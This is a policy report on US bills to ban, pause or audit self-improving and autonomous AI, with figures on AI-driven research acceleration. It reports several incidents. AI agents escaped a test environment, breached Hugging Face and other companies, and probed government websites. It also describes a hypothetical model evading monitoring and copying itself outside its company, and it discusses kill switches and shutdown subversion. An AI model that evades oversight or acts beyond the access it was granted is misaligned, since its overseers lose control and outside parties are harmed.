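# Will Governments Adopt Rules on Self-Improving and Highly Autonomous AI?

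## What the proposed rules would govern, and why they came up in 2026

Rules on self-improving and highly autonomous AI concern systems that can do the research that produces their own successors, or act for long stretches without a person approving each step. AI laws written before 2026 mostly covered finished products and the people who use them. The newer proposals would regulate the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, including what they do with a model before anyone outside the company can use it. In the US Congress, drafting is at an early stage. In the first week of December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and discussion drafts in circulation, with no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final text.

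### Why the two terms are hard to write into law

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Definitions differ on how much of the work the AI has to do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* applies it to "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, who defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI".

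A rule that used the strict definition would probably apply to nobody today, since people still direct the research at every company that has published on the matter. OpenAI's definition would cover every frontier developer, and arguably a student who trains a small model with the help of a coding assistant.

One way around this is to regulate AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development that AI does in place of people. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, took this approach in a bill described in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. Under the bill, federal evaluators could ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that no human reviewed.

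A rule based on a quantity would still need a threshold, and there is no obvious place to set one because AI is taking over the work task by task. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. AI researchers also use the same tools as ordinary programmers. OpenAI's researchers work with coding agents (AI programs that write, run and correct software over many steps), and their colleagues most praise the agents' skill at fixing faults in research infrastructure. A statute that restricted "AI for AI research" would have to distinguish repairing a training cluster from repairing any other large computer system.

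AI development is also hard for outsiders to see. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when outside reviewers reported on them in November. A law that applied only from public release would not cover those models while the company kept them for internal use. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the laboratories.

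A highly autonomous system plans and carries out long tasks in the world with little or no human approval of each step. This category raises a different difficulty, because whether a model fits it can change from day to day with the permissions its operator grants. Autonomy also varies by task. OpenAI put its agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

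The usual general measure of AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in the original version. METR's 20 November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on work that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR post behind that update, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which complicates any plan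 to write a threshold in hours into law.

### What the measurements show

The simplest figure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, which estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads". The increase is hard to doubt, but the 26% figure is less certain than it looks because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

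The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The qualification "under human direction" is important because, over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully. The November edition reported that the unaided success rate on tasks of that length had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October, and on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to 46%.

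Other figures measure inputs. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what that increase in code could mean for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies together the amounts of each kind of work, each raised to the power of its share of time, then eight times the code multiplies total output by 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. This result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and it applies only to an individual's output. A company's progress also depends on computing power and on choosing the right experiments.

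The figure that matters most for policy is how much AI has sped up a company as a whole, and the answer changed during the autumn. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Legislators who still cite the August statement are using a figure that its outside reviewers think was too low.

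METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

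There are good reasons to treat this estimate with caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two that METR itself gave: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model sped up their own work around twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

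Outsiders also cannot check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. "About twice as fast" is therefore the best guess of well-placed reviewers, and the public has to take a good part of it on trust.

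METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a cleaner method in a very small pilot. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older model reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot covered only one task, chosen because its result is easy to score. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helps a person who would otherwise work alone.

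AI laws usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, a set amount of calculation used in training. If METR is right that training compute does not explain the acceleration, these thresholds are a poor measure of self-improvement, though they may still identify the companies well enough.

### How the subject reached legislators

In June, Anthropic asked for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

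The same month, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents broke out of their testing environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Members of Congress cite this incident, and Whitesides' office complained that no federal agency had known of it in advance. Strictly speaking, the incident was a failure to control autonomous systems during internal use, not a case of AI building better AI. The two subjects have come up together since, partly because both concern what companies do out of public view. The Whitesides bill responds to the incident with monitoring of AI that builds better AI.

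In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to develop self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that his resignation was the main motive for talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill. Semafor's anonymous sources knew about the talks and had reason to promote the bill. On 9 September, OpenAI lobbied congressional offices for mandatory national requirements. By the next day, Senator Josh Hawley had written to the company with 16 questions about the July attack.

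On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, but President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Late in the month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. These events first led to a voluntary accord between Trump and six company heads, centred on internal and external auditors. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic came about five weeks later.

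### Five kinds of rule

The proposals differ most in what they would let a government do. From mildest to most severe:

1. Monitoring: an agency collects information on how far AI R&D automation has gone. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill would give this job to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.
2. Disclosure and audit: developers have to publish or hand over information, and outsiders check it. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models.
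3. Emergency orders: the government can suspend or restrict the development, use or release of a particular model. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, combines such orders with audits and disclosure.
4. Licensing: a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine.
5. Prohibition: nobody may build the thing at all. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

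Imprecise definitions cause more trouble further down this list. An agency can monitor AI R&D automation with a rough definition and refine it as data come in, but a court deciding whether a company broke a ban needs a definition clear enough that the company could have known in advance what was prohibited.

A weakness of emergency orders is that stopping a single model might leave the laboratory nearly as busy as before. In August OpenAI restricted work on one model, Astra, to high-security research environments. In the training runs the company analysed, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Some lawmakers also want companies to preserve a "kill switch", a working means of stopping their own systems after a breach. Without one, a company could be unable to obey an order to stop.

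### From a bill to a working rule

In the United States, a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber sends it to a committee. Most bills get no vote there and go no further. If the committee approves the text, the chamber's leaders decide whether to bring it to the floor. The House can pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate open until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, a step called cloture, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without reaching a final vote. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Sponsors short of time or votes often try to attach their text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill.

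All unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of any 2026 bill that hasn't passed by then will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

A bill is enacted when it is signed, but its duties may not enter into force until much later. Enforcement can come later still, because an agency first has to hire staff, write detailed rules and find a breach it can prove. In California, for example, news outlets reported in September 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed AB 1405, a companion to SB 813, and the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register of AI auditors that the law requires. If Anthropic kept to the pace that METR estimated, it would make more than four years of progress, measured at the older rate, between the signing and that deadline.

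## US bills to ban or pause self-improving AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) combines prohibition and licensing, the two strictest kinds of rule. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, has proposed a narrower ban aimed at self-improving models. As of 29 September, his Human Control Over AI Act was still a plan he had described to reporters.

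### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also halt work on "advanced AI" until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many.

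The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

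The penalties would apply to violating either the pause or the ban, or trying to evade them. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company and cancels its charter. The sponsors' summaries list no lesser penalty for a company. That may weaken the threat, because prosecutors would probably hesitate to dissolve one of the country's most valuable firms over a disputed training run.

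The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

### Defining superintelligence in a criminal law

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published on 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a wide range of fields or tasks, and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The release that accompanied the text, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Some outlets,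 including MeriTalk, reported the earlier version, which is probably why accounts of the bill disagree.

The earlier version could have made existing products illegal, because current models do at least as well as most people at many kinds of written task. Under the later version, a prosecutor would have to show that a model was better than humans in most domains, which is a much higher standard, though not much clearer.

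The ban does not specify which humans the model has to outperform. If the comparison is with an average adult, a prosecutor might already have a case against several companies, but if it is with the best specialist in each field, the ban would probably not apply to any current model. It also does not specify how to count domains. Mathematics could be one domain or thirty, and models do much better on tasks that are easy to check than on tasks that need judgement, so whoever drew up the list could largely determine whether the ban applies.

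The definition also covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence would have to come from simulated attacks, weapons-design exercises and expert opinion about what a system might do with more access to the outside world. In a criminal trial, the jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the system could destroy or disempower humanity, even though it had not done so.

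Under the "void for vagueness" doctrine, American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. A company charged under the bill would almost certainly invoke this doctrine. The department could address the problem by publishing a list of tests and passing scores, so that developers could find out in advance whether a model was legal. But the tests would have to keep up with models whose capabilities METR already finds hard to measure, and a developer could train a model to stay just below the prohibited level.

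President Trump has made the terminology more confusing. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that US government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If Congress passed a ban, courts would still apply the statute's own definition, but outside court the same word would refer to both the banned technology and every AI product on sale.

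Republican Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an older bill with similar criteria, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced systems. It was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, evaluators would check whether a system can run for long stretches on its own, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps alter itself to "circumvent human control". These terms are about as vague as the ones in the Sanders–Casar bill, but the vagueness matters less because the terms guide evaluators rather than define a crime.

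Hawley's bill punishes a much simpler act. Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody may deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements for developers, which include giving the government detailed information about matters such as training and architecture. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation. To decide whether a company handed over this information, a court does not need to decide whether the company's model is smarter than people. Hawley's phrase about circumventing human control is also worth copying because it distinguishes dangerous self-modification from routine self-modification.

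### How the bill treats self-improvement

The bill covers self-improvement in a separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" rather than in its two-part definition of superintelligence. Roll Call reports that the list would include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar described the bill as banning systems that display these characteristics. In Stan's milder account, the sponsors treat self-modification only as a warning sign. A company could commit an offence by building such a model under Casar's description, whereas under Stan's the department would examine the model more closely.

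Casar has also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, and in the sponsors' release he promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Developing new AI is different from a system modifying its own functions, since a model that writes the training code for its successor leaves itself unchanged. A coding agent that writes itself a new tool or saves notes for its next session does change its own functions, but few people worry about that. A rule against self-modification could therefore cover such agents yet miss the AI development that worries the sponsors. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" comes closer to describing their concern, but it leaves open how much of the work people would have to keep.

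The pause would limit self-improvement indirectly, by stopping the large training runs that turn research into better models. It might not stop the research itself, because developers test many ideas in small experiments that use far less than 10^25 operations. If the bill restricted only the development of advanced systems, a company could use its existing models to run small experiments throughout the pause, then apply the results in its first large training run afterwards. The sponsors could close this gap by also covering the use of advanced models in AI research, but they would then have to define AI research, which the compute threshold lets them avoid.

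### Khanna's narrower ban

Khanna's bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams, in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, reports from the same CNBC interview that the ban would cover AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. A new federal agency would write and enforce safety measures, and independent auditors embedded in every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency.

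Khanna described self-improving AI more plainly to NBC as "AI that can train itself," in remarks carried by IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He added that nobody can build it yet and that governments should act before anybody can. By his account, then, the ban would bind no company on the day it took effect. That makes it easy to accept, and a company that says it has no plans to let AI train itself would have trouble explaining why it opposed the bill. The ban would also do nothing about the speed-up that developers report today, in which AI does a growing share of the work while people direct it.

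The sponsors of the two bills seem to disagree about whether AI can already improve itself. The Sanders–Casar release says "we have learned" that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI, while Khanna regards self-improving AI as still to come. They are probably describing different points on the same path, but a law has to specify which point it covers. Khanna supports the Sanders–Casar bill, which he has said would specifically target recursive self-improvement.

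Khanna's criminal penalties are better drafted than his ban, at least in outline. They would apply to developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These acts leave records, so an investigator can establish that an engineer switched off a log without determining whether the model had begun to improve itself.

### How the bills would apply to a working laboratory

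A company's models might write most of its code, propose experiments, and run the ones that staff approve. The leading developers describe their own research in similar terms.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would breach the pause if it kept developing a model above the 10^25 threshold. A rival whose staff wrote all their code without AI would have to stop too. The permanent ban probably wouldn't apply under the later definition, because skill at coding and experiments falls well short of skill in most domains. The provision on self-modification might or might not apply. A prosecutor would point out that the models edit the code that produces their successors. The company would reply that no model had altered itself and that a person had approved each experiment.

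The new department would presumably settle most such questions through its rules and charters. But the pause would begin before the department existed, so for a time there would be criminal penalties and no specialist body to interpret them. The Justice Department would have to decide which cases to bring, and judges and juries would have to decide what the law covered. A company unsure whether it could lawfully fine-tune an old model, meaning train it further on new examples, might stop that work too, and the sponsors might not object to that.

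After the pause, the company would need to get a charter, file a plan, and get approval for public deployment. If approval is required only for public deployment, the company could finish a new model and use it internally for months without a decision from the department. Self-improvement happens during internal use, so the strictest check in the licensing system would come after the main risk had begun. The department could still intervene earlier through the filed plan and its monitoring, but how well that worked would depend on rules nobody has written yet.

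The same company would probably fall outside Khanna's ban, because staff approval counts as human input. It could stay outside the ban by paying someone to approve thousands of experiments without reading them. Embedded auditors are a sensible safeguard, since they could see how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they refuse one. But the law would have to define real approval before the auditors' findings could lead to a penalty. The company would face a more immediate legal risk from Khanna's list of forbidden acts, because an engineer who turned off logging to speed up a harmless run might commit a crime.

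### The case for a ban and the objections to it

The bill's supporters point to incidents from the summer, and MeriTalk summarises the ones that Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had reached four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access. The sponsors argue that developers who can't contain their current models should not build stronger ones. In his office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders complained of "a frightening new story" nearly every day about companies losing control.

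These incidents are good evidence that testing and containment were poor, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because better containment rules would address the same failures. The sponsors' case for a ban also depends on the claim that control will get harder as models become more capable, and some people inside the industry agree with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) included statements of support from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. These endorsements show that some people close to the technology are concerned, but not how common that concern is.

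Sanders' office also pointed out on 3 September that the major developers had said they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some training after the breach. But OpenAI chose when that pause began and ended, and a rule would take that choice away. Casar told reporters that AI is the only industry in which firms set safety limits according to their own tolerance for risk.

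Some critics of the bill share its sponsors' worries. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, objects to regulation altogether and told CNN that members of Congress are "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. The sponsors can partly answer that their bill leaves the detailed rules to a department advised by scientists. But Congress itself would write the definition of superintelligence, where its lack of expertise is most obvious.

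The objection about China is stronger. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the pause would come before the negotiations. A country that has already stopped has less to offer in exchange for a rival's promise to stop, though it may more easily convince others that it is serious. Export controls might slow Chinese developers in the meantime, but the sponsors have not explained what would happen if the controls failed.

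Khanna's answer is to seek a treaty. He argues that the Chinese government does not want to lose control of AI models either, and that self-improving AI threatens a closed society even more than an open one. He may be right about China's interests, but each side would still need to know what the other was doing inside its laboratories, which is why Khanna wants the treaty to include monitoring. A treaty could build on existing efforts to pass national bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the United States and Britain, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. None of these efforts applies to the Chinese developers that the objection is about.

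The pause has no fixed end, and this is the easiest fault to fix. Its length would depend on how quickly an administration could staff an entire department and write rules, and a major federal rule usually takes a year or more. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Supporters could fairly answer that a fixed end date would let companies wait for the pause to expire, whether or not anyone had made the technology safe. A better compromise might be a deadline for the department, with Congress voting on any extension. Hawley's bill already has a modest version of this, giving the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up the evaluation programme.

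### Support and prospects

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. When the text came out three weeks later, an AP report carried by the Los Angeles Times gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. Neither outlet estimated a numerical probability that it would pass.

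Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate in November. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which would let them revise the definitions. They will also face competition from possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028, who have been releasing their own AI plans. A Democratic majority would make a committee hearing much more likely, but it would not by itself provide the 60 votes needed for cloture in the Senate or the signature of a president who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

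## The FRONTIER Act: audits, disclosure and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let companies keep building more capable models, but the largest companies would have to let outside assessors inspect how they control the risks. If a model posed an urgent danger, the Secretary of Commerce could order the company to stop developing or using it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a third version, which Obernolte has not endorsed.

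### The June draft

The discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was 269 pages long and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its main duties applied to "large frontier developers". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes these as companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. This group would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

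Each company would have had to publish a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan for identifying and managing the most serious risks. It would also have had to publish its risk assessments before releasing a new model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked every six months that the company was following its plan, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

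In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models, also for three years. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, explained that the draft would "federalize" the leading state laws on frontier safety, which are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that those laws would survive, but the FAQ is better evidence of what the sponsors intended.

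Other Democrats objected to the exchange. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The commission's co-chairs, who include Representative Ted Lieu, said the draft was no basis for "productive dialogue". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in a Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. ARI had already begun running ads in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

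### What H.R. 9925 requires, and of whom

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a much shorter bill that dealt only with frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the proposed Sanders–Casar pause. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies are placed in tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

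| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model it releases; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with Commerce; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
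| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the yearly auditor checks only whether a company is following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

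"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, though the people who would suffer the damage might not accept those odds. AI that speeds up research could pass this test especially easily, because its developer can always forecast enormous benefits.

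The bill also requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that defeats its developer's controls and materially raises the risk. Under the July version, a company would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe that an incident had happened, and would have to indicate whether the incident involved internal use. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post comparing the two versions. The Hugging Face breach would very likely have qualified as a loss of control. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited a model's escape from its testing environment that week and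 argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

A laboratory that sold nothing would fall below the revenue threshold however much it spent, so it could use powerful models internally for years without publishing a framework or hiring an assessor. This is a serious omission because a laboratory can pursue self-improvement without customers. A test of spending alone, such as $5 billion over 36 months, would cover such a laboratory. Another fault is that Commerce could raise the thresholds but never lower them. The bill tells officials to take account of more efficient algorithms, but these let a company reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

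Commerce might also struggle to carry out the act. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the July bill never mentions CAISI and drops the June draft's $100 million a year. An Under Secretary for AI Security would license the assessors and write the rules, but the bill creates that position in a single line of its definitions. Fees would pay for the company register, and the bill provides no other funding.

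### From an assessment to an emergency order

A top-tier company might use an unreleased model to run much of its research. If its assessor reports that the company keeps poor records of what the model's agents do and recommends better logging, the company has 14 days to tell the assessor what it will do. The assessor then has seven more days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the company must send Commerce a summary that includes the assessor's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

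The company could still leave its logs unchanged. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, grant access or file reports, but none for ignoring a recommendation. It leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those rules exist, an assessor who finds a serious but not urgent fault can do little except report it.

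Two months later, the model evades its monitoring and copies itself to a server outside the company. The company must report this within 72 hours. Once the assessor decides that its earlier findings no longer hold, it has seven days to file a new report. If it concludes that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then issue a provisional order. Normally the company first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip these steps by explaining in writing that the danger is too close to wait for them. The order takes effect when the company receives it and can cover all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. For example, the Secretary could let the company's staff study the model in isolation but forbid them to use it for research on its successor.

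The company then has ten days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

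Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Defying the order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who did so wilfully. A company just inside the top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would exceed its revenue. Executives of much richer companies would probably worry more about prison than about the fine.

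The legal argument would centre on the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, under the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
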